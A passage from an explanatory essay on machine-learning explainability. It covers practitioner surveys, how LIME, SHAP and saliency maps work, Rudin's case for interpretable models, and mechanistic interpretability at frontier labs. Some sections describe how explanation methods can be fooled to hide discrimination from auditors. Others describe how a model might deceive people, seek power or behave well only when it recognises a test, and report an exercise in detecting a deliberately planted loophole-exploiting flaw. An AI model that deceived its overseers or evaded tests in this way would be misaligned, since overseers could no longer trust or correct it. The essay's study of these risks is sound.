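The interviewees had several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a misleading pattern. An engineer can use such a conflict as a clue, but a company may not want customers to see it. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some might have let outsiders reconstruct private data. It was also hard to generate counterfactuals that were possible in real life. Bhatt and colleagues add that organisations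 often lacked a clear idea of what they wanted an explanation to achieve. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, and in some organisations it became a formality.

The data scientists who did not yet use the tools mostly wanted them for similar purposes. They hoped to learn why a model performed badly on certain cases, which inputs they could drop, and whether changes in the data after release would affect its predictions. In finance, models also had to pass internal audits that regulators required, and some companies needed reasons to give to customers.

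The sample clearly leans toward organisations where one would most expect explanations to reach the public. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led the interviews with the first group, and most organisations in the second belonged to the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice. This slant makes the main result more convincing. The result also suggests that a practitioner could use explanation tools every day without disagreeing with LeCun, because finding faults helps improve a model's performance.

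### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the Kaggle or KDnuggets question in a comparable way. Kaggle ran another survey the next year, but its *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2019* (2019) concentrates on data scientists' education, employment and tools. Without a second measurement, we can't tell whether the share who called models black boxes, 35% in 2018, later rose or fell.

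The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly survey British financial firms about AI, and these surveys are the closest thing to a record of attitudes over time. The Bank's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reports replies from 71 firms. They rated poor explainability as the greatest risk that machine learning posed to them, although they considered none of the risks high. When asked to name specific risks, 36% mentioned a lack of explainability, fewer than mentioned bias (52%) or poor data (43%).

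Two years later, 118 firms answered the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The sample and the questions had both changed, so the results can't be reliably compared with those from 2022. The three highest-rated risks now all concerned data, which might suggest that firms had become less worried about opacity. But transparency and explainability ranked among the top three non-regulatory obstacles to using AI, with about 16% of firms calling them a large obstacle and 38% a medium one. They had not been among the top five obstacles in 2022, which might suggest that firms had become more worried.

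The 2024 survey is more useful as a picture of practice at the time. Of the firms that used AI, 81% used some explanation method, and more than half used at least three. The most popular were rankings of input importance, at 72%, and Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP, at 64%. Bhatt and colleagues had found the same preference about five years earlier. However, the firms were answering their own regulators, so they had a reason to present themselves as careful. The Bank of England also counted firms, not models, so a bank that calculated Shapley values for its credit model but did nothing to explain its chatbot would have been among the 81%.

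Firms were adopting foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as language models. These made up 17% of AI uses in the 2024 survey, and firms rated only 12% of these uses as having a high impact on their business. A ranking of inputs is much less helpful for a system that reads a long contract and writes a summary than for a credit model that uses income and debt. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) lists the difficulty of explaining generative AI among the risks that a forum of British regulators and companies planned to examine in a report that year. This shows that regulators considered the problem unsolved, but it doesn't establish how worried engineers were.

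There is little recent evidence from outside finance. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, says little research has examined what explanations such engineers need. Its review of earlier work states that engineers mainly use explanation tools for debugging and that data scientists trust these tools too much. These statements match findings from around 2020 and may rest on them, so they aren't independent evidence that practice stayed the same. The review also describes 22 interviews at the BBC, where official AI principles called for explainability but teams interpreted and applied them differently.

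A clearer change is that firms bought more of their AI from outside suppliers. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed to understand it completely. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to suppliers' models, which accounted for a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. These models were as likely as firms' own to have a high impact, so they must also have accounted for about a third of high-impact uses. The Bank published its fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in 2026. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside AI was by then present in 53% of high-impact systems. The 53% and the earlier third may not count exactly the same thing, but if they are comparable, more data scientists in finance now depend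 on models they did not train. They can calculate Shapley values for their own credit model, but a supplier may not let them see the weights of its language model.

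## The academic dispute over explaining black boxes

The Shapley values a data scientist calculates for a credit model are one kind of feature attribution. Starting in 2018, researchers published tests in which popular attribution methods gave misleading results. Some concluded that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can understand. Others tried to repair the methods. Much of the dispute is about what the attributions measure.

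### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, apply LIME, their method for explaining a single prediction, to a classifier that decides whether a message in an online discussion is about Christianity or atheism. The calculation has four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the message, each with a different random set of words deleted.
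2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of atheism.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original message and σ sets how slowly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the words present. It may use only a handful of words, and errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

The linear model's weights are the attributions. A large positive weight means that deleting the word tends to lower the predicted probability of atheism. For photographs, the software greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words. LIME needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain some behavior, such as a model labeling sepia photographs "retro", because no single patch is responsible.

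SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Imagine that all the inputs are missing at first and then arrive one at a time, and that someone records how much the output changes at each arrival. The change may depend on who arrived earlier, so the Shapley value of an input is its average over every possible order:

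φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here F is the full set of inputs, S is any subset of F that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output with every input missing. Lundberg and Lee proved that they are the only additive attributions with this property and two others: a missing input gets zero, and an input's value doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the weights in step 3 follow a particular formula instead of Ribeiro's rule of thumb.

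The proof gave SHAP a mathematical authority that LIME lacked, but it doesn't define what it means for an input to be missing. Most models can't run with an input left blank, so the software substitutes a fixed baseline value or values from other people's records. It usually treats the inputs as independent, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

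Gradient saliency, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, is simpler. For each pixel, the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score for a class changes as that pixel changes slightly. It then overlays the image with a map in which pixels with large gradients appear bright.

### A case where two methods disagree

An invented credit score shows how these methods can contradict each other without any mistake in the arithmetic. The score is

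f = min(1, x₁) + 0.4 × x₂

where x₁ is the applicant's years in their current job and x₂ is the number of loans they have repaid. The job can earn at most one point. An applicant with two years in the job and one repaid loan scores 1.4.

The gradient for the job is 0, because the applicant has already reached the cap and another month would change nothing. The gradient for loans is 0.4. For the Shapley values, take a baseline applicant with no time in the job and no repaid loans, who scores 0. With two inputs there are only two orders:

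| Order of arrival | Change from the job | Change from the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4 |
| Loan first | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.0 | 0.4 |

By the gradient, the loan is the most important input and the job is irrelevant, but by the Shapley values, the job matters more than twice as much as the loan. The gradient shows an applicant what would raise the score now, while the Shapley values show why it is higher than the baseline applicant's. If the lender chose a baseline applicant with one year in the job, the Shapley values would become 0 for the job and 0.4 for the loan, the same as the gradient. A customer given only a bar chart labelled "importance" could not tell whether it showed what would raise the score or why the score was higher than the baseline applicant's.

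### Tests of saliency maps and attention

The example assumes that each method at least responds to the model it is supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some methods don't. The group, mostly from Google Brain, included Been Kim, who had welcomed the surge of interest in interpretability a year earlier.

They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change completely. Maps of plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, a method based on one of the network's last layers. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomised. Maps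 from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also stayed the same.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. The networks got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits for these networks. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

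These results explain how a useless map could look convincing. People expect a classifier to look at the bird, so a map that traces the bird's outline satisfies them. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it describes their effect correctly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results also depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label. The original test still became part of ordinary research practice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to the maps from a new image classifier.

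Language researchers had a similar argument about attention, a component that weights each word in a text and combines the words accordingly. The weights look like an explanation, and many papers presented them as one. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient measures of importance. They also found that very different weights could lead to the same prediction, which makes it hard to say that the model gave its answer because it attended to a particular word.

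In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention explains a model's predictions depends on what counts as an explanation. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with a model that gives every word equal weight and a check of how much attention varies across training runs of the same model. The alternative weights did badly on one of these tests, so they concluded that the earlier work had not ruled out attention as an explanation. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and concluded from experiments on people's trust in the models that attention still failed as an explanation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon".

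### Explanations that hide discrimination

A company may also want its explanations to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) considered a company that wants approval for a discriminatory model and expects a regulator to examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial records, and the researchers found that a program could often tell these from records of real people. A dishonest developer can therefore build a system that discriminates against real applicants but shows no discrimination on the artificial records used to test it.

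Slack and colleagues built such systems from models that based every prediction on race or gender. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. On the artificial records, each system relied on a harmless decoy input. The table gives the share of test cases in which the disguise worked, meaning that race or gender no longer ranked as the most important input.

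| Data | Hidden input | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | Race | 100% | 100% |
| Loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. With two decoys, the disguise worked in 67% of cases for defendants and 71% for communities. The systems built to fool SHAP also matched only 75% to 91% of the original discriminatory models' predictions, while those built to fool LIME matched all of them.

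The experiment is strong evidence that a regulator shouldn't clear a company's model on the basis of these explanations alone. It is much weaker evidence against using them when developers examine their own models and have no reason to disguise them. Other researchers have since tried to make the two methods harder to fool, as in *SHLIME* (2025). A regulator could also look at many decisions together, as Norvig suggested. That would have exposed all three models, because they discriminated openly against the real people in the data.

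### What practitioners do when explanations conflict

Even honest developers have to deal with explanation tools that disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used such tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal for which one explanation listed a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another listed it as a reason to approve.

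The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. Whether two explanations disagree can depend on the measure used. One of their measures, *feature agreement*, is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. Another, *rank agreement*, counts only the inputs that both explanations put in the same position. If one explanation ranks the top inputs as income, debt and age, and another ranks them as age, income and debt, their feature agreement is 100% and their rank agreement is zero.

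On a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 10% for most pairs of methods. Rank agreement is a strict measure, and explanations that scored low on it could still share many of their top words. Plain gradients and a close variant, for example, had 61% in common. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Two gradient methods produced practically unrelated pixel rankings on the same images, with a correlation of 0.001.

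In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and the gradient method Gradient×Input 7.0% of the time. They often cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and about as often they preferred whichever explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because a doctor who did so would reject an explanation showing that the pneumonia model treats asthma as protective, even though the hospital needs to know this.

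Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners either resolved such conflicts by arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve them. This figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two would try to measure which explanation was more faithful. The sample is too small to estimate how common each response is, but the answers fit Kaur and colleagues' earlier observation that data scientists misread the charts and still trusted them.

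### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought better explanation methods would not solve the problem. Her 2018 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, argued that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start.

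Her main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they cannot be completely faithful. If a simple explanation reproduced everything the black box computes, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answered that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model fitted to COMPAS may use race even if COMPAS doesn't. Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining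 why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute.

However, the claim that every explanation must be wrong is too broad. It applies to simple models that imitate a black box, but a counterfactual explanation is narrower and can be exactly true. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change that would alter the decision may differ from person to person and may leave out facts that are not in the database.

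The other half of the argument is that readable models are not less accurate. Rudin called the supposed trade-off a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or the number of previous arrests, and criticised DARPA's chart of it for containing no data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it let the team find faulty data and false assumptions.

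Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if any of these rules applies:

- the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20;
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the defendant has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in general, but it took under a minute on this data.

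Rudin points out that using so many factors also raises the risk of data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. But COMPAS is a weak test of whether readable models can replace neural networks, because experts designed it by hand and, by Rudin's account, it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts were paying for a secret, complex model without getting better predictions.

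Rudin proposed that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. She acknowledged that interpretable models often take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies can earn more from a secret formula than from three published rules.

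### The FICO credit challenge

A competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO provided a better test. In 2018, FICO released data on about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit, with 23 facts about each. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain their predictions.

Rudin joined a team that built a readable model. It sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as the length of a person's credit history, and calculates a small risk score for each. It then combines the ten scores into one. The team also built in some common sense, so that a longer credit history, for example, could never raise the estimated risk. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared it with other models:

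| Model | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's additive model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |

The differences are too small to show that the readable model was better, but they give a lender no reason to prefer a black box. All four models used inputs that the team had converted into ranges, such as a credit history of under 48 months. With the original numbers, XGBoost fell to 70.9% and the neural network to 68.4%. Preparing the data carefully therefore mattered more than choosing between a readable model and a black box. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original entry, had similarly argued that most algorithms perform about equally well when inputs are already meaningful.

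IBM won first prize with a still simpler model, which had two rules with three conditions each, according to *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021). The model was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. Two students at New York University came second, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*, and the Duke team won a separate recognition award.

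The judging method favoured short models. FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to guess what each model had predicted. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed 30%. People can quickly predict the output of a two-rule model, but such a model isn't necessarily the best one for a bank. When Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm behind IBM's entry, it had an AUC of only 0.621, because such rules divide applicants into two groups and can't rank the people within each group. A bank needs that ranking if it sets interest rates by risk.

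People drew opposite lessons from the competition. FICO announced that the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable", although the first-placed model was very simple. Rudin and a co-author, Radin, wrote that entrants were supposed to build a black box and explain it, and that one team broke the rules by making a readable model (the abstract of their account is on the Inclusive Design Research Centre's page *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*). In its announcement, FICO described the task more loosely, as building models that were both accurate and explainable.

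### How far the criticism reaches

The evidence for Rudin's position comes mostly from tabular data, where each column means something to a person. In image recognition, where the inputs are pixels, deep networks have a large advantage. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, accept that deep learning leads in computer vision but claim that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even among deep networks. The credit and crime data can't support a claim that broad, but they do support Rudin's milder proposal, since a developer can't know whether a readable model would be good enough without trying one.

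Imperfect explanations can also help people find faults. The classifier of messages about religion was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer can act on such a clue by deleting the word and running the classifier again, so the explanation doesn't have to be perfectly faithful. Similarly, a network that read chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which identified the type of machine. Rudin concedes that either an interpretable model or an explanation of the black box would have revealed this.

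The two approaches can also work together. Arya and colleagues describe a chip manufacturer whose engineers wanted a small decision tree they could read. IBM used an accurate neural network to guide the training, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The engineers then controlled certain pressures and acid concentrations more tightly, and the number of usable wafers rose by 1.3%. IBM was reporting on its own software, but the gain in output is a practical result, which most studies of explanations lack.

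Some researchers have tried to reduce these disagreements. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods give more similar answers, and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. This could spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so developers would still need to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

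### Formal limits and language models

By 2026 the critics also had mathematical proofs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods such as SHAP that divide the whole output among the inputs and treat sums of models consistently. It shows that these attributions alone may be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near a particular case.

The invented credit score makes the difficulty easy to see. Keep the 0.4 points per repaid loan and change only how the score treats years in the job:

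| Points for the job | Shapley value at two years | Effect of staying slightly longer |
|---|---|---|
| One point per year, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | None |
| Half a point per year | 1 | Score rises |
| Rises to 2 at one year, then loses 1 point per year | 1 | Score falls |

All three scores give the applicant the same Shapley values, 1 for the job and 0.4 for the loan, so the applicant can't learn from these values whether to stay in the job. The theorem does not rule out other ways of finding out, such as the lender changing the years in the job slightly and running the model again.

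*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When inputs carry much the same information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a lender knows applicants' income and the income tax they paid. Retraining may produce one model that relies on income and another, equally accurate, that relies on tax. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and tax first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of the models, and a ranking that leaves the two inputs unranked is incomplete. The core proof takes four lines, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it.

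This is another example of Breiman's Rashomon effect, which also applies to readable models. Lasso regression, a linear method that drops unneeded inputs, may give all the weight to income and none to tax. Someone who reads that model correctly could still wrongly conclude that tax is unrelated to repayment. The paper offers practitioners a template for disclosing how unstable their rankings are, a more modest response than giving up attributions.

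The criticism has had a more visible effect on how researchers test new methods than on which methods companies use. Shapley values were still among the most popular tools in British finance in 2024, years after Slack and Krishna published their results.

The arguments against post-hoc explanations apply at least as strongly to language models. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on text than on tabular data, even though their network only sorted news articles into four topics. A language model may read thousands of words and write hundreds, and each word it writes could have its own set of attributions. These models also rely heavily on attention, which is not enough by itself to explain their predictions, according to the 2023 survey.

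Rudin's remedy is much harder to transfer to language models. Her proposed ban applies only where an equally good readable model exists, and nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a contract or write a program. The ban would still apply to a lender who wanted to use a language model to assess applicants by their incomes and debts, because readable models already do that well. For tasks that only large networks can do, some researchers have turned to studying the computations inside the network.

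## Frontier laboratories and the study of what happens inside models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure a trained network follows by studying its weights and the numbers that pass between its layers. Much of this work has taken place at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Its purpose differs from that of explanation in lending or medicine. A lender explains a refusal because a customer or regulator wants the reason, whereas the laboratories hope to find dangerous faults that tests of a model's behaviour would not reveal.

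### From image classifiers to language models

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set the agenda that March with *Zoom In*, an essay from OpenAI. It proposed studying neural networks the way the first microscope users studied cells. The researchers spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, the small units that each compute one weighted sum, rather than looking for a simple explanation of a whole network. They worked mainly on an image classifier called InceptionV1.

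The essay makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues called speculative. The first is that the basic parts of a network are features, each corresponding to a direction, meaning a particular mix of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, whose algorithms people can understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, although Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for this.

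Researchers described a circuit that detects cars. Its weights make a neuron respond when window detectors fire above wheel detectors in an area of the image. They tested a simpler circuit, which detects curves, much more thoroughly. They worked out an algorithm from its weights, then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to carry out the same algorithm. The new circuit behaved much like the original, a reconstruction that would not have been possible from a saliency map.

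Many neurons were harder to interpret because they responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues also found that the network had a dedicated car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spread the car signal across neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition. It probably lets a network store more concepts than it has neurons, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

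Olah left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that they made interpretability research central to the company and moved it from images to language. In 2021 they quickly found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, but most neurons responded to a jumble of words and concepts. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* treated superposition as the obstacle the team had to remove before it could begin its larger plans.

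### Faults that a test might miss

Amodei explains why a company would fund this research. Since nobody designs the internal workings of a language model, training could produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Developers can question the model and watch what it does, but Amodei compares this to trying to find out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

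This is a more serious objection to LeCun's argument from testing than the pneumonia case was. A drug has the same effect in a trial as it does after it is sold. But a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

Bereska and Gavves give a similar reason in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), presenting the field as a way to help prevent catastrophes as AI systems become more powerful and harder to understand. The older motives remained. Amodei also mentions mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain, and says Anthropic will try to sell interpretability to industries that value explanations. He adds that competitors who dislike that prospect should invest in interpretability too.

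### An older field with similar methods

Other researchers were looking inside language models before the laboratories were. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two communities that did similar work for years with little contact. The older one grew out of computational linguistics and was publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016. Wiegreffe, who had earlier defended attention as a possible explanation, belonged to this community. Its members trained classifiers to detect grammatical information in a network's layers and linked single neurons to sentiment or syntax. Their first dedicated workshop, in 2018, became one of the most popular at the field's conferences.

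Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to separate circuits from saliency maps, which were losing credibility after tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues. The term marked a real difference among people who studied images. It was much less clear what it added once Olah's group and its followers moved to language, where researchers already studied neurons and layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings:

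- research that identifies causes inside a network, by changing something and observing the effect;
- any research that examines a network's internals;
- research by members of the newer community, whatever their methods;
- all interpretability research on language models.

Many newcomers had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. They were drawn in by arguments that language models threatened human existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums or met at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. When they began submitting papers to conferences, established researchers complained that they ignored earlier work. One of these researchers, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

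The new label nevertheless attracted funding and students. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, gave millions of dollars in grants, and older researchers increasingly described their own work as mechanistic. A count of papers that use the term would exaggerate any change in attitudes, because some of the growth came from people who had been worried or curious about opacity for years.

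### How a sparse autoencoder works

By 2023, Anthropic and several other groups were using sparse autoencoders to address superposition. Amodei traces the technique to signal processing. As a language model reads a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much smaller network that rewrites this list as a far longer one in which almost every entry is zero.

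1. *Encode.* The encoder computes f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). Here x is the activation, Wₑ holds one row of weights for each feature and bₑ holds one offset for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in f is the strength of one feature.
2. *Decode.* The decoder computes x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is a direction, and the decoder adds these directions together in the amounts listed in f. The offset b_d is the same for every activation.
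3. *Measure the loss.* The loss is L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets how much they cost.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets over many activations to make L small. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each activation with few features. Developers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at one, because training could otherwise halve the strengths and double the lengths, which would reduce the penalty without simplifying the description. Some later versions penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength.

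Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has only two units but has to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) |
| Cars | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Music | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The encoder's weights are the same numbers, and all the offsets are zero. When the model reads a sentence about cars, the activation is (−3, 4). Multiplying it by each row of weights gives −3 for dogs, 5 for cars and −1.4 for music, and ReLU turns these into 0, 5 and 0. The decoder multiplies the car direction by 5 and gets back (−3, 4). The autoencoder has isolated cars even though neither unit alone stands for them.

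A sentence about dogs and cars, each with strength 5, gives the activation (2, 4). The encoder now outputs 2 for dogs, 2 for cars and 0 for music, so it identifies the correct concepts but underestimates their strengths. The reconstruction is (0.8, 1.6), less than half the size of the original. Real layers have thousands of units, so they can represent many directions that barely interfere, but the reconstructions are still imperfect.

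Training does not label features, so researchers collect passages of text that strongly activate a feature and look for what they have in common, or ask another language model to do so. One feature Anthropic found was active for musical genres that express discontent. Researchers can also change a feature's strength and observe the effect. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

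A recovered feature is therefore a direction in the activations and a label that somebody has given it. The bridge experiment is good evidence that the bridge feature's direction affects the model's output as its label suggests. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, and a different λ can produce a different set of features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

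### Tracing one answer through a model

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. Their main example was the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

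The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, using a method that the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes. Its 30 million features replace the parts of the network that process each word separately, and it reuses the original's attention patterns. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original, "error nodes" that nobody can interpret make up the difference. The researchers then drew a graph of how the features affected one another and removed the weaker connections.

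In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. Because the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

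This is good evidence that an intermediate step about Texas helped produce the answer, although the model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The stand-in is open to Rudin's objection that a simple imitation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, but the researchers checked its main predictions on the original network, which is more than users of saliency maps usually do.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, however, that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they call "existence proofs", and believed that even in these they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Such cases are not enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever plans to deceive its users, because a prompt that leads it to do so may be among the other three quarters.

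### Amodei's target date

In an essay published a month later, Amodei wrote that recent results had convinced him that the field was on the right track. He announced that Anthropic aimed by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a dependable scan for problems such as lying, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users bypass safety rules.

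The first forecast is a company's goal, and the second is a bet on some time between 2030 and 2035. Amodei also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the scan could easily come too late.

Amodei's best evidence that interpretability methods could find faults came from an exercise at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew the model had a flaw, and Amodei does not claim that they needed the tools to find it.

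Amodei asked other laboratories to put more resources into interpretability and wanted governments to make companies disclose how they use it before releasing a model. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models, because the methods were too immature to know what the law should mandate. He also supported restrictions on chip exports to China, partly because a longer American lead might give interpretability time to catch up.

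### Google DeepMind's negative results

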